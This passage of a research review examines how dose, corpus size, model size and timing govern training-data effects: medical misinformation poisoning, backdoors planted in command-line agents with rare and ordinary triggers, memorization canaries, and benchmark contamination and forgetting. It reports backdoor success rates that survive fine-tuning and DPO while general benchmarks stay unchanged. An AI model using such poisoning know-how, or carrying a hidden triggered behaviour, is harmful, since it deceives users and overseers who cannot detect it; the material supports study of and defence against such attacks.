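In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of The Pile, a widely used training dataset, with medical misinformation. According to TechSpot, The Pile had over 14 million references to the 60 topics they considered, in about 4.5% of its documents. The first experiments replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on a chosen medical field, and the models produced more harmful content on other medical subjects too. The researchers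 then lowered the dose to find where the effect would stop.

The researchers, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, say that harmful content still increased by 4.8% when vaccine misinformation made up 0.001% of training tokens (1 million of 100 billion, or 2,000 articles). TechSpot reports that instruction tuning did not remove the effect. A small dose can therefore matter even when a lot of ordinary text covers the same subject, though a modest rise in harmful answers is a much weaker effect than a backdoor that works almost every time.

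The researchers also estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles. They multiplied 2,000 by 20, the ratio of the two corpus sizes. This assumes that the number of articles needed grows in proportion to the corpus and that the larger model is no easier to poison. If either assumption is wrong, the number could be far lower. If the number needed did not depend on corpus size, it would still be 2,000, so the figure of 40,000 reflects an assumption about scaling rather than a finding.

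### When the response is general quality

Alber and colleagues found no difference between their poisoned and clean models on standard medical benchmarks. Small targeted doses often leave general performance intact, so Halder and colleagues used larger shares to study broad damage. They trained poisoned and clean models with the same architecture, number of tokens and training schedule, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

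Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

Over the shares they tested, this followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the corpus.

The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, although a simple argument predicts that a should be 2. A little poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance. The damage should therefore be proportional to ε², so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the harm. Halder and colleagues prove that no sufficiently smooth model of this kind can produce exponents that are not whole numbers. Their explanation is that text contains rare but important examples, and training that learns from these extremes also gives poison more influence.

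In their solvable regression model, a parameter q describes how rare the extreme examples are. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the ratio of parameters to data stays fixed, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. If q is 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poisoned share a hundredfold would reduce the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

In the language models, both C and a grew with model size and drifted during training. A larger C makes the larger model more vulnerable at high shares, but a larger a makes the damage fall faster as the share shrinks, so which model is damaged more can depend on the dose. A statement such as "1% poison raises perplexity by so much" is incomplete without the model size and training length.

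### What remains after post-training

Fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data weakened the preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted. At a dose of 0.1%, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift in preference (7.4 of 18.6 points). The two largest models kept less than 15%, even though they had trained on far more poisoned tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, the remaining shifts were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at the three doses, so a hundredfold increase in dose made almost no difference after fine-tuning.

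Some of this decline may come from the test format. Graf and colleagues questioned the base models in the same format as the poisoned text, but the fine-tuned models in a chat format. A preference tied to one format could seem to disappear when the format changes. The fine-tuning recipe was also identical at every model size, and larger models may have learned more from it.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend when they planted a backdoor in command-line agents. In the main experiments, they trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. They then trained each model on clean data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on shell tasks. They used two triggers, a rare string and an ordinary one that can occur in a normal request, and trained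 three models with different seeds for each combination.

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the planted command. It covers the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned document tested.

| Trigger and parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Final range across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
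| Ordinary, 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 to 30.6 |
| Ordinary, 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 24.4 to 83.5 |
| Ordinary, 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 87.9 to 96.7 |
| Rare, 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.0 to 3.6 |
| Rare, 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.3 to 9.4 |
| Rare, 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 3.8 to 20.0 |

Fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model has not yet learned the chat format used in the test, so it rarely produces a usable command. Once fine-tuning teaches it the format, what it learned from the poison can affect its actions. A test straight after pretraining would have missed most of the danger in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. DPO then had almost no effect, and reinforcement learning had at most a modest one.

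Success rates are high when a prompt counts as a success if any one of 32 attempts works. On a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. Both effects are still clear, because clean models never produced the command and, after post-training, the poisoned models almost never produced it without the trigger. Poisoning did not lower average scores on general benchmarks, which were 58.5% for the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models and 58.3% for the clean one.

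The post-training data here was unrelated to the backdoor, unlike the data in the simulated alignment of Pythia. Ordinary post-training does not seem to reliably remove a backdoor it never activates.

This may be why model size had opposite effects in the two studies. Clean chat data contains no triggers, so fine-tuning on it does little to change how a model responds to one. An untriggered preference affects ordinary questions, and fine-tuning on ordinary answers can weaken it. But the lack of a trigger can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and colleagues found that untriggered preferences survived both fine-tuning and DPO. They spread 100 million tokens over 100 comparisons, or about 1 million each if they divided them evenly. Graf and colleagues used up to 52 million tokens for a single comparison and still saw most of the effect disappear. The post-training recipes also differed,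 and no one has yet swapped them while keeping the poison the same.

The greater vulnerability of larger models is easier to interpret in the agent study than in most others. Hu and colleagues used the same corpus size, dose and peak learning rate for all three models, so neither dilution nor a lower learning rate complicates the comparison. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. That is a long extrapolation from 4 billion parameters, although the trend for the rare trigger shows no sign of levelling off in their results.

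### The same dose with very different results

With 0.1% poison, the 4-billion-parameter agent's attack success rate was 92.7% for one trigger and 10.5% for the other. The rate was 3.2% when Hu and colleagues used their less effective kind of document with the ordinary trigger. The number of poisoned tokens, their share of the corpus and the model size were the same in all three cases. These differences are much larger than most of the dilution effects researchers are trying to detect, so we can learn little about the effects of count or proportion by comparing thresholds between studies that used different poison.

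Hu and colleagues found that, at 4 billion parameters, the success rate of the rare-trigger backdoor fell from 20.0% at a dose of 0.1% to about 1% at both 0.01% and 0.0005%, with one model at each dose.

One pair of results fits neither count nor proportion. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8% with the rare trigger. The three models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens had ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the poisoned share, yet they averaged 4.0%, and the best reached 9.4%. For dilution to explain this, g would have to exceed

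log 10 / log 2.5 ≈ 2.5

which is far above complete dilution. Variation between runs is a likelier explanation, and two more seeds at 50,000 documents would be a cheap way to check.

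## Canaries and repeated passages: how memorization grows with the number of copies

The dose needed to implant a backdoor varies widely with the behaviour and the trigger. Memorization is easier to compare across experiments, because researchers only need to check whether a model predicts an inserted text better than it would have without training on it. Memorization experiments also give some of the clearest evidence that a fixed number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus.

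### Ranking a random string

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the standard test. They took a fixed format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, filled in the digits at random, and inserted the resulting canary into the training data. After training, they ranked the canary by probability against every other string that fits the format. Its exposure is

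exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Nine digits allow a billion candidates, so exposure can range from 0 to 29.9.

| Rank among a billion candidates | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 2 | 28.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1 million | 10.0 |
| 500 million | 1.0 |
| 1 billion | 0 |

Each halving of the canary's rank adds 1 to its exposure. If a model has learned nothing about the canary, every rank is equally likely, so an exposure of 10 or more happens by chance only about once in a thousand tries. The candidates that the researchers did not insert act as the comparison group, so the test needs no second model.

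Carlini and colleagues tried this on a network with about 600,000 parameters, trained on 5 megabytes of financial news. The canary, 281265017, ranked first among the billion candidates, but the model gave the sentence a probability of only about 1 in 25,000. That was roughly 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. The most likely first digit was 0 rather than the correct 2. A systematic search would therefore find a secret with maximum exposure, even if the model would not recite it to someone who typed the first few words.

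Exposure values can't be compared across canary formats. An exposure of 30 is enough to identify a nine-digit number, but in another model an exposure of 60 was not enough to extract a canary made of random words, because there were far more candidates. Within a single format, though, exposure is very sensitive. It can detect slight memorization that never appears in the text a model generates, which is why *Unmasking the Secret Code* still uses the formula in 2026.

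The early experiments covered very different corpus sizes. In a small English-to-Vietnamese translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, a single copy gave the canary an exposure of about 10, and four copies were enough for the model to memorize it completely. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails, which they trained on a billion sequences. In that model, a canary needed 10,000 copies to reach an exposure of 10, and canaries with a frequency of one in a billion showed no sign of memorization. The researchers attributed the difference to the amount of training data.

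In both models, an exposure of about 10 took one canary per 100,000 sequences. Treating the two as points on one curve gives

g = log(10,000/1) / log(1,000,000,000/100,000) = 1

which is complete dilution. Training on the same data several times would not change this, since it multiplies the copies and the other text equally. But the exact match is partly luck. The models did different tasks and had different canary formats, and Carlini and colleagues found that training settings alone can make a large difference to memorization in models that are almost equally accurate. All of them were also recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers in today's language models. Still, those differences would have to be huge to explain a 10,000-fold gap in copies on their own.

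### Repeated text in an existing corpus

In the next influential study, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used sequences that already occurred between 2 and 900 times in The Pile instead of inserting new ones. They grouped these by frequency, with 1,000 per group at each sequence length, and tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters that had trained on the dataset. They counted a sequence as extractable if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly when given everything before them.

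The share of extractable sequences rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Model size had a similar effect, with a tenfold increase adding 19 percentage points. Prompt length did too. The largest model completed 33% of sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

The number of copies was not randomly assigned, so frequent sequences may simply be easier to predict. To check, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the recall came from training on The Pile. This comparison does not show how much each extra copy contributes. A licence notice that appears 500 times probably also has many near-copies with a different name or date, which a model can learn from but which are not included in the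 count. And because every model trained on the same corpus, the study cannot separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of their proportion in the training data.

The straight-line relationship is also not fully settled. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Kandpal and colleagues in which memorization grew more than proportionally with the number of copies. The two results may well be compatible. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often models emit a duplicated sequence without being given its beginning. That rate can keep climbing long after a model can complete the sequence when given the beginning, whereas the share of sequences a model can complete has to level off before it reaches 100%.

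### The same copies in a larger corpus

*Hubble* added the missing random assignment and tested two corpus sizes. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained 8-billion-parameter models on both. Memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger, on nearly all tasks across copyright, privacy and benchmark contamination. Among the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task at the same number of copies.

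The detection rates that Wei and colleagues publish for these two models show how large the effect of model size is. Given one text that the model trained on and one that the researchers left out, the table shows how often choosing the text with the lower loss would correctly identify the training text. Chance is 0.50.

| Inserted text | Parameters | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
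|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 1 billion | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Passages from little-read books | 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 1 billion | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 1 billion | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
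| Questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 8 billion | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard 8-billion-parameter model, which trained on none of these texts, scores between 0.46 and 0.55 on the same comparisons. The values for a single copy are therefore barely distinguishable from noise, but with 256 copies the comparisons identify the text every time.

For the book passages, 16 copies in the larger model match 64 in the smaller one. By interpolation between doses, the smaller model would need about 53 copies of a biography to match 16 in the larger model, and about 117 copies of an MMLU question. The models actually have 1.2 and 8.3 billion parameters, so the number of copies needed falls as a power of model size, with an exponent s of about 0.7 for passages, 0.6 for biographies and 1.0 for questions. These values are rough because they come from only two model sizes,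 with one run of each.

The same tables do not give g, because they cover only the 500-billion-token models. Wei and colleagues plot the results for the two corpora side by side but do not fit an exponent. If dilution were complete, 64 copies in the larger corpus would have slightly less effect than 16 in the smaller, because the corpus is five times as large but the dose is only four times as large. *Hubble* firmly establishes the direction of the effect, but the contamination experiments by Bordt and colleagues are more informative about its size. In those experiments, 12 copies lost all detectable benefit as the corpus grew about sevenfold.

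In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of the test questions was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks: PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. The effect of one copy is hard to detect in a single question, but an average over more than a thousand questions can reveal it.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert some benchmark questions a known number of times, use them to learn how a model's loss differs between memorized and unseen questions, and then correct the inflated benchmark score. Ten examples were enough to calibrate the simplest detectors. Detection was again close to chance at one copy and nearly perfect at 64 or more. For MMLU questions with 16 copies, however, the detection rate using loss was 0.72, compared with 0.86 in the original *Hubble* results for the same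 model. This gap is another reason not to read much into small differences in the table.

Dilution protects privacy only if the number of copies of the sensitive text stays the same as the corpus grows. A developer who doubles a web crawl may also collect twice as many copies of somebody's address, so the address's share of the data does not fall. Wei and colleagues recommend using dilution alongside deduplication, which directly reduces the number of copies. In one experiment that Xiong and colleagues cite, models trained on data that still contained duplicates generated ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on deduplicated data.

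### A threshold for each measure

How many copies it takes to memorize a passage depends on what counts as memorizing it. *Hubble* detected memorization of Wikipedia passages at 4 copies when it measured loss, but only at 16 when it tested for exact reproduction. To test reproduction, Wei and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 100 word for word.

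Exact reproduction fails if even one token out of 100 is wrong, so a model whose first choice is right 97% of the time would succeed only about 5% of the time if errors were independent. Training on four copies can therefore improve predictions throughout a passage without raising the rate of exact reproduction above zero. In a copyright dispute, one side could then truthfully say that the model had memorized the passage, and the other that it could not reproduce it.

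Recall depends just as much on how much of the text the prompt provides. With 16 copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens, the larger model supplied missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt included the biography up to that point, but accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained only the person's name. The type of detail also mattered. The models could complete a person's long random identification code when given the full preceding text but not when given the name alone, while they could produce email addresses accurately with every kind of prompt.

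Chat logs gave the weakest results. Wei and colleagues inserted conversations under invented usernames, then asked the model to match a description of a person's character and interests to one of ten usernames. The descriptions were never in the training data. After 64 copies of a conversation, the best accuracy was 34%, compared with 10% for guessing. Wei and colleagues describe all such results as lower bounds, because a better prompt might reveal more.

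### When the copies are not identical

For their paraphrase experiment, Wei and colleagues had another language model rewrite the biographies and the MMLU questions. A biography assigned 64 copies appeared in 64 different wordings, each with all the same personal details.

Training on exact copies worked better when the prompt closely resembled the original text. When the prompt supplied all the other details and a choice of answers, the 8-billion-parameter model was right every time after training on exact copies and 89% of the time after training on paraphrases. When the prompt contained only a name, training on paraphrases worked better at high doses. This is probably because exact copies train the model to continue one particular text, while varied wording encourages it to link each detail directly to the person. The 1-billion-parameter model could not generate the details from a name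 after training on paraphrases.

Inserting paraphrased MMLU questions had no benefit, and both models scored at chance on the originals. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models could not generalize from the paraphrases. A simpler explanation may be that the models had not learned how to pick the right letter in a multiple-choice question, in which case they could know the answer and still fail. Without any inserted questions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scores 28% on this four-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, while the one trained on 500 billion tokens scores 54%. Repeating the paraphrase experiment on the larger corpus would test this explanation.

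Exact copies of questions also taught the models little beyond those questions. WinoGrande asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and its questions come in pairs where a small change in wording reverses the answer. Training on one question made the models worse at its partner than at questions they had never seen. When the researchers inserted questions in multiple-choice form but tested the models on the same questions as sentences to complete, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

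Overlap between texts can spoil an experiment. ELLie, which tests whether models understand sentences with words left out, contains groups of questions that share an opening sentence. Random assignment put members of the same group at different doses, and the perturbed models correctly answered more than half of the questions assigned zero copies, while the standard models scored close to 0%. Wei and colleagues exclude ELLie from their evidence on dilution.

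The training objective can also change how repeated text is presented to the model. In fill-in-the-middle training, developers cut a text at two random points and move the middle part to the end, so that the model learns to predict it from the text on both sides. von Arx and Dieudonné compared this with ordinary left-to-right training in two 3-billion-parameter models, using the book excerpts with 1 to 128 copies described earlier. In fill-in-the-middle training, each copy of an excerpt had different cut points, so the copies contained the same words in different orders.

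Both models had to continue excerpts after 100 tokens of context. Of roughly 337,000 test passages, 3,279 were extractable from the left-to-right model and 2,230 from the fill-in-the-middle model. Most of the difference came from passages with a moderate number of copies. Extraction rose more steadily with fill-in-the-middle training, which was slightly ahead at 128 copies but needed more copies to catch up on longer passages. Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that left-to-right copies all reinforce the same long continuation, while fill-in-the-middle copies, each cut differently, spread the learning over many shorter pieces.

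The two models performed almost equally on general tests, so the comparison is well matched. But each objective had only one main run, and the repeated excerpts made up nearly 5% of the corpus, while *Hubble* was designed to stay well under 3%.

### Why poisoning may behave differently

At a fixed dose, a larger corpus weakened memorization in *Hubble* but hardly affected Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. This may be because only the corpus grows in the *Hubble* comparison, while the model and corpus grow together in the best-known poisoning comparison.

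From *Hubble*'s 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to its 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion, complete dilution would multiply the number of copies needed for memorization by 5. Given the values of s calculated above, the larger model's efficiency would divide that number by 3.3 to 7.3. The net change would be a factor of 0.7 to 1.5, so the number of copies needed for memorization would look nearly constant too. Both models are public, so researchers could check this prediction without training anything.

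This cannot be the whole explanation, because the learning curves of Souly and colleagues' fixed-size models imply that g is below about a third. Those models received 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, fairly similar to the 12 to 60 that *Hubble*'s larger model received.

A more likely explanation is the difference in what the models had to learn. Before a model trained on the book excerpts in the fill-in-the-middle study, predicting a token in them was about as hard as choosing among 37 equally likely tokens, or 5.2 bits per token. To recite 100 such tokens, a model must store around 520 bits, and later training can damage any of them. Learning a gibberish backdoor requires storing far less. The lack of competing text probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because no other document contains a random canary either, and the canaries in Smart Compose still seem to have been heavily diluted.

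A simple calculation shows how the speed of forgetting could decide between count and proportion. Suppose that each copy adds the same amount to a model's memory of a text, and that this memory fades exponentially over a typical span of τ tokens. After N evenly spaced copies in a corpus of D tokens, what remains is proportional to

N × (τ/D) × (1 − e^(−D/τ))

If the memory lasts much longer than the training run, this is close to N, so the result depends on the number of copies. If the memory fades much faster, this is close to N × τ/D, so the result depends on the copies' proportion of the data. When D equals τ, g is about 0.4, and when D is five times τ, it is about 0.97. Real forgetting is more complicated, and the German backdoor in Pythia, for example, faded roughly logarithmically. But the calculation shows that memorization could depend on proportion and poisoning on count even if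 both follow the same rule, provided that backdoors fade more slowly than passages.

Researchers could find out by putting the same passages and the same gibberish backdoor in two 1-billion-parameter models, one trained on 100 billion tokens and the other on 500 billion, with doses closer together than *Hubble*'s fourfold steps. At *Hubble*'s rate, a pair of runs would take about 6,800 GPU-hours, less than a single 8-billion-parameter run on the smaller corpus, although testing several doses of the backdoor would take several pairs. If the passages needed about five times as many copies in the larger corpus but the backdoor needed no more documents than in the smaller one, the difference would come from what the model learns. If both needed about five times as many, the near-constant number of poisoned documents would be due more to short training runs and larger models' efficiency than to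 anything special about backdoors.

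## How timing and later training change the effect of a dose

The calculation above assumes that the copies of a text are spread evenly through training. The model has much more time to forget the copies if they all come at the start of the run than if they all come at the end. Two doses with the same count and the same share of the corpus can therefore have very different effects.

*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) shows that examples can have more effect when they come later in training if the network gradually forgets what it has learned. A neural network was trained for 600 updates on the same 153,600 samples in three different orders, with extra examples of certain associations placed early, evenly or late. At every update, a decay weakened what the network had already learned. The final probability the network gave those associations was 0.42 with early placement, 0.64 with even and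 0.72 with late. Without the decay, early and late placement differed by only 0.02.

### Benchmark questions as a dose

Benchmark contamination is convenient for studying timing in language models because the response is simply a gain in accuracy. Bordt and colleagues pooled questions from seven multiple-choice tests, kept 10,000 out of training, and inserted others with their correct answers 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. (The paper gives the third dose as 36 in some places and 32 in others.) They also tried single copies, but these often changed accuracy by only one or two points, within the margin of error.

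The tests contain many near-duplicates. Two entries in PIQA, for example, ask how to close a cabinet, and the answers are "push the door shut" and "shut the door". Inserting one and holding out the other would contaminate the comparison group, so the researchers filtered out near-duplicates, discarding 29,756 of the 33,410 questions in one test. To check the filter, they tested a model that scored over 97% on inserted questions. It scored 42.2% on held-out ones, compared with 41.9% for a clean model.

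The table shows the gain over held-out questions, in percentage points, for models trained on compute-optimal corpora with the copies at random positions throughout.

| Parameters | Held-out accuracy | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 5.9 | 14.7 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 11.0 | 25.2 | 44.5 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 15.6 | 32.1 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
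| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 43.3 |

The last column falls with model size only because of saturation. All four models answer 95% to 96% of these questions correctly, and the larger ones had less room to improve. The questions a model would otherwise have missed are more informative. With twelve copies, the smallest model answers about 25% of these correctly, and each of the two largest answers 63%. So up to 774 million parameters, larger models' greater efficiency more than makes up for the larger corpus.

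### What happens after the last copy

Bordt and colleagues measured forgetting by training the 124-million-parameter model on 15 times its compute-optimal corpus and inserting the questions only between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The difference in loss between inserted and held-out questions peaked at the end of that window. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the difference had shrunk considerably, although all four doses still raised accuracy. After 12.5 billion tokens of clean text, five times the compute-optimal amount, they found no difference in accuracy at any dose, even 144 copies.

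The difference in loss keeps shrinking only if the clean text is new. When the researchers trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the difference leveled off above zero. A developer who makes many passes over a small corpus should therefore expect less forgetting than from the same number of new tokens.

Inserting four copies of four benchmarks at a checkpoint of OLMo-7B, a larger model, produced the same pattern. Accuracy immediately rose by an average of 17 points. After 25,000 more updates, or 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The gains on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy were no longer significant, and those on HellaSwag and PIQA were down to about 2 points. OLMo-1B gained 15 points and lost 96% of that gain within 1% of its remaining training. The larger model took 5.9 times as many tokens to forget, in line with its size.

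If that ratio holds more widely, models trained far beyond the compute-optimal amount of data should forget a great deal. Llama 3 8B trained on about 94 times its compute-optimal amount, so a question inserted halfway through would be followed by 47 times that amount. In the small model, five times the compute-optimal amount erased the effect of 144 copies. This extrapolates far from two OLMo models and one small one, and Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget random strings and personal information at a different rate from benchmark questions.

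Spacing may matter too. In the runs with copies throughout training, questions whose copies came mostly early gained the least, as expected, but questions whose copies centred on the middle of the run gained more than those whose copies centred on the end. Bordt and colleagues suggest that spaced repetition helps a model remember. However, copies bunched in the middle have the same average position as copies spread evenly, so average position can't show whether copies were spaced out. A proper test would assign the spacing in advance.

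### The replication at seven times compute-optimal

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the contamination experiment in their shared run, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about seven times its compute-optimal amount of data. When copies were inserted throughout training, the gain was about 1 point at 4 copies and 19 points at 144. The gain again increased with model size.

They inserted another set of questions only between one and two times the compute-optimal number of tokens, then trained without them for the remaining five multiples of that number. Most of the effect disappeared, but the gain at 144 copies remained statistically significant. They describe this as agreeing with the original study, although the original reports complete forgetting at that dose. It seems safer to conclude that the effect of heavy contamination fades a great deal than that it always vanishes.

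The uneven pattern mentioned earlier also appeared here, with a significant gain at 4 copies but not at 12 or 36. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect differences between the question groups, but group size may also have contributed. The sets with copies throughout training contained 8,000 questions at 4 copies, 5,000 at 12 and 2,000 at each of the two highest doses. If the early set had the same sizes, a difference of about 1.2 points would be significant at 4 copies, but a difference of about 2 points would be needed at 36. The control model never trained on any of these questions, so its accuracy on each group would show whether some groups were easier.

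In the same run, Bordt and Pawelczyk also measured how a model forgets text it has trained on only once, by tracking the loss on each batch they had swapped in. The loss dropped sharply, reached its lowest point about 25 updates after the model trained on the batch, and then rose towards the loss of a model that had never trained on it. They suspect that momentum delays the low point, because it makes the optimizer continue partly in the direction of recent updates.

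### *Hubble*'s early and late insertions

Wei and colleagues tested timing with a wider range of texts. They trained six 1-billion-parameter *Hubble* models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the passages, biographies and test questions only during one half or one quarter of each run.

The model that received its copies in the first quarter of training had not memorized the texts by the end. The model that received them in the last quarter had memorized more than the regular model, whose copies were spread throughout training. In saved checkpoints, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose during the insertion period, peaked as insertion ended and then declined.

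Comparing the first quarter with the last is cleaner than comparing the last quarter with even spacing, which changes density as well as timing. With 256 copies, one appears about every 47 updates when they are confined to a quarter of the run, and about every 190 when they are spread evenly. The model's stage of development also differs between early and late insertions, and the evidence on how this affects memorization is mixed. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, cites findings that later checkpoints memorize more readily, but also that models absorb text best 10% to 20% of the way through training.

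Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training. This takes little effort if developers can identify the text, but then they could often remove it instead. The advice also fails if the same text appears again in a later training stage.

### How much of the forgetting is weight decay?

Bordt and colleagues trace part of the forgetting to weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every update. The optimizer AdamW multiplies each parameter by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, and then adds the new gradient step. What an early update contributed therefore shrinks with every later one. The fraction left at the end is

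w = product of (1 − γλ) over all later updates ≈ exp(−λΛ)

where Λ is the sum of the learning rates over those updates. With λ at 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, w falls to 1% after about 150,000 updates.

The researchers tested this by continuing to train the contaminated 124-million-parameter model with four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay made the model forget the questions faster, but at every setting it forgot them sooner than w alone would predict. Without any weight decay, it still forgot, but more slowly, and a statistically significant gain remained after 12.5 billion clean tokens.

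*Hubble*'s published settings support the same conclusion. Its learning rate falls from 0.0004 to 0.00004 over 48,000 updates, with a weight decay coefficient (λ) of 0.1. If the decay works as in AdamW, about 35% to 55% of what updates in the first quarter of training added to the parameters should remain at the end. But the final model had not memorized the texts, so most of the forgetting probably came from later updates overwriting what the model had learned.

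Bordt and colleagues also use w to estimate forgetting in runs they could not afford to repeat. By this measure, OLMo-7B has lost almost all of the direct contribution from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B has lost almost all of that from its first 10%, if its developers set λ to 0.1. These estimates are rough, and early text can still have an influence after its direct contribution is gone because it also affects the course of later training.

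The learning rate matters even without weight decay. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a model that answers search queries by generating identifiers for web pages. Its developers used no weight decay but report that Λ governs how much the model forgets. They therefore placed the query-page pairs with the most traffic near the end of training, when the learning rate was falling and little training remained.

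### The learning rate when a copy appears

A copy has a larger immediate effect when the learning rate is high, but a high learning rate afterwards also helps erase that effect. Banaei and colleagues separated the two influences by measuring their inserted documents at checkpoints throughout OLMo 2 1B's midtraining, during which the learning rate fell steadily to zero. In the table below, the effect is the gain in log-probability per token from a single copy, and the last row is the product of the two rows above it.

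| | Inserted before update 4,000 | Inserted after update 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak effect | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| Share of the peak remaining at the end | 21% | 82% |
| Approximate final effect | 0.018 | 0.018 |

By the end of training, the early documents had lost about four-fifths of their peak effect. Across all positions, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These percentages are upper limits, because the first checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after the document and missed the true peak. Someone who tested only the finished model could miss this forgetting, because they would find almost no relation between a document's position and its effect.

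Banaei and colleagues point out that the near-perfect cancellation depends on the learning-rate schedule. In *Hubble*, the average learning rate in the last quarter was about a sixth of that in the first, but the late texts still had a much larger effect. The effect of *Hubble*'s early texts had at least 75 billion tokens of later training in which to fade, compared with at most 50 billion for any document in the midtraining experiment. The midtraining experiment also started from a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Given these differences, the two results do not conflict.

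### Why late insertion can hide dilution

A test soon after insertion overstates the effect the same number of copies would have over a full training run, unless the learning rate is already close to zero. When Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of benchmark questions at an OLMo-1B checkpoint and tested the model immediately, its accuracy rose by 15 points. In the replication, four copies scattered over 210 billion tokens raised the accuracy of a similar-sized model by about 1 point. The models, questions and formats differ, so the ratio is not exact, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A few leaked questions in a midtraining mix may therefore raise benchmark scores more than the same number scattered through pretraining.

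Timing can also change whether an effect appears to depend on the number of copies or on their proportion of the corpus, as the earlier calculation of fading memory shows. The table extends that calculation to other positions and gives the dilution exponent g for N copies in a corpus of D tokens, where τ is the typical span over which memory fades.

| Position of the copies | Memory at the end is proportional to | g when D = τ | g when D = 5τ |
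|---|---|---|---|
| All just before the end | N | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly spaced | N × (τ/D) × (1 − e^(−D/τ)) | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| All at the start | N × e^(−D/τ) | 1 | 5 |

The text, the model and the rate of forgetting are the same in all three rows, but g ranges from no dilution to far more than proportion alone would produce. If an experiment adds documents at the end of runs of different lengths, their count will determine the measured effect, however quickly the model forgets. This limits Souly and colleagues' checkpoint test. They measured the backdoor within a few updates, so the test shows whether earlier clean text makes a model harder to poison, but not how much later clean text would weaken the backdoor.

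## Facts inserted at controlled frequencies and the thresholds for learning them

When a model sees copies of a text at intervals during training, what it remembers depends on how much it retains from each copy until it sees the next. Experiments with invented facts have measured this retention and suggest that a model may never learn a fact that appears too rarely, however long it trains.

### Gains that fade between exposures

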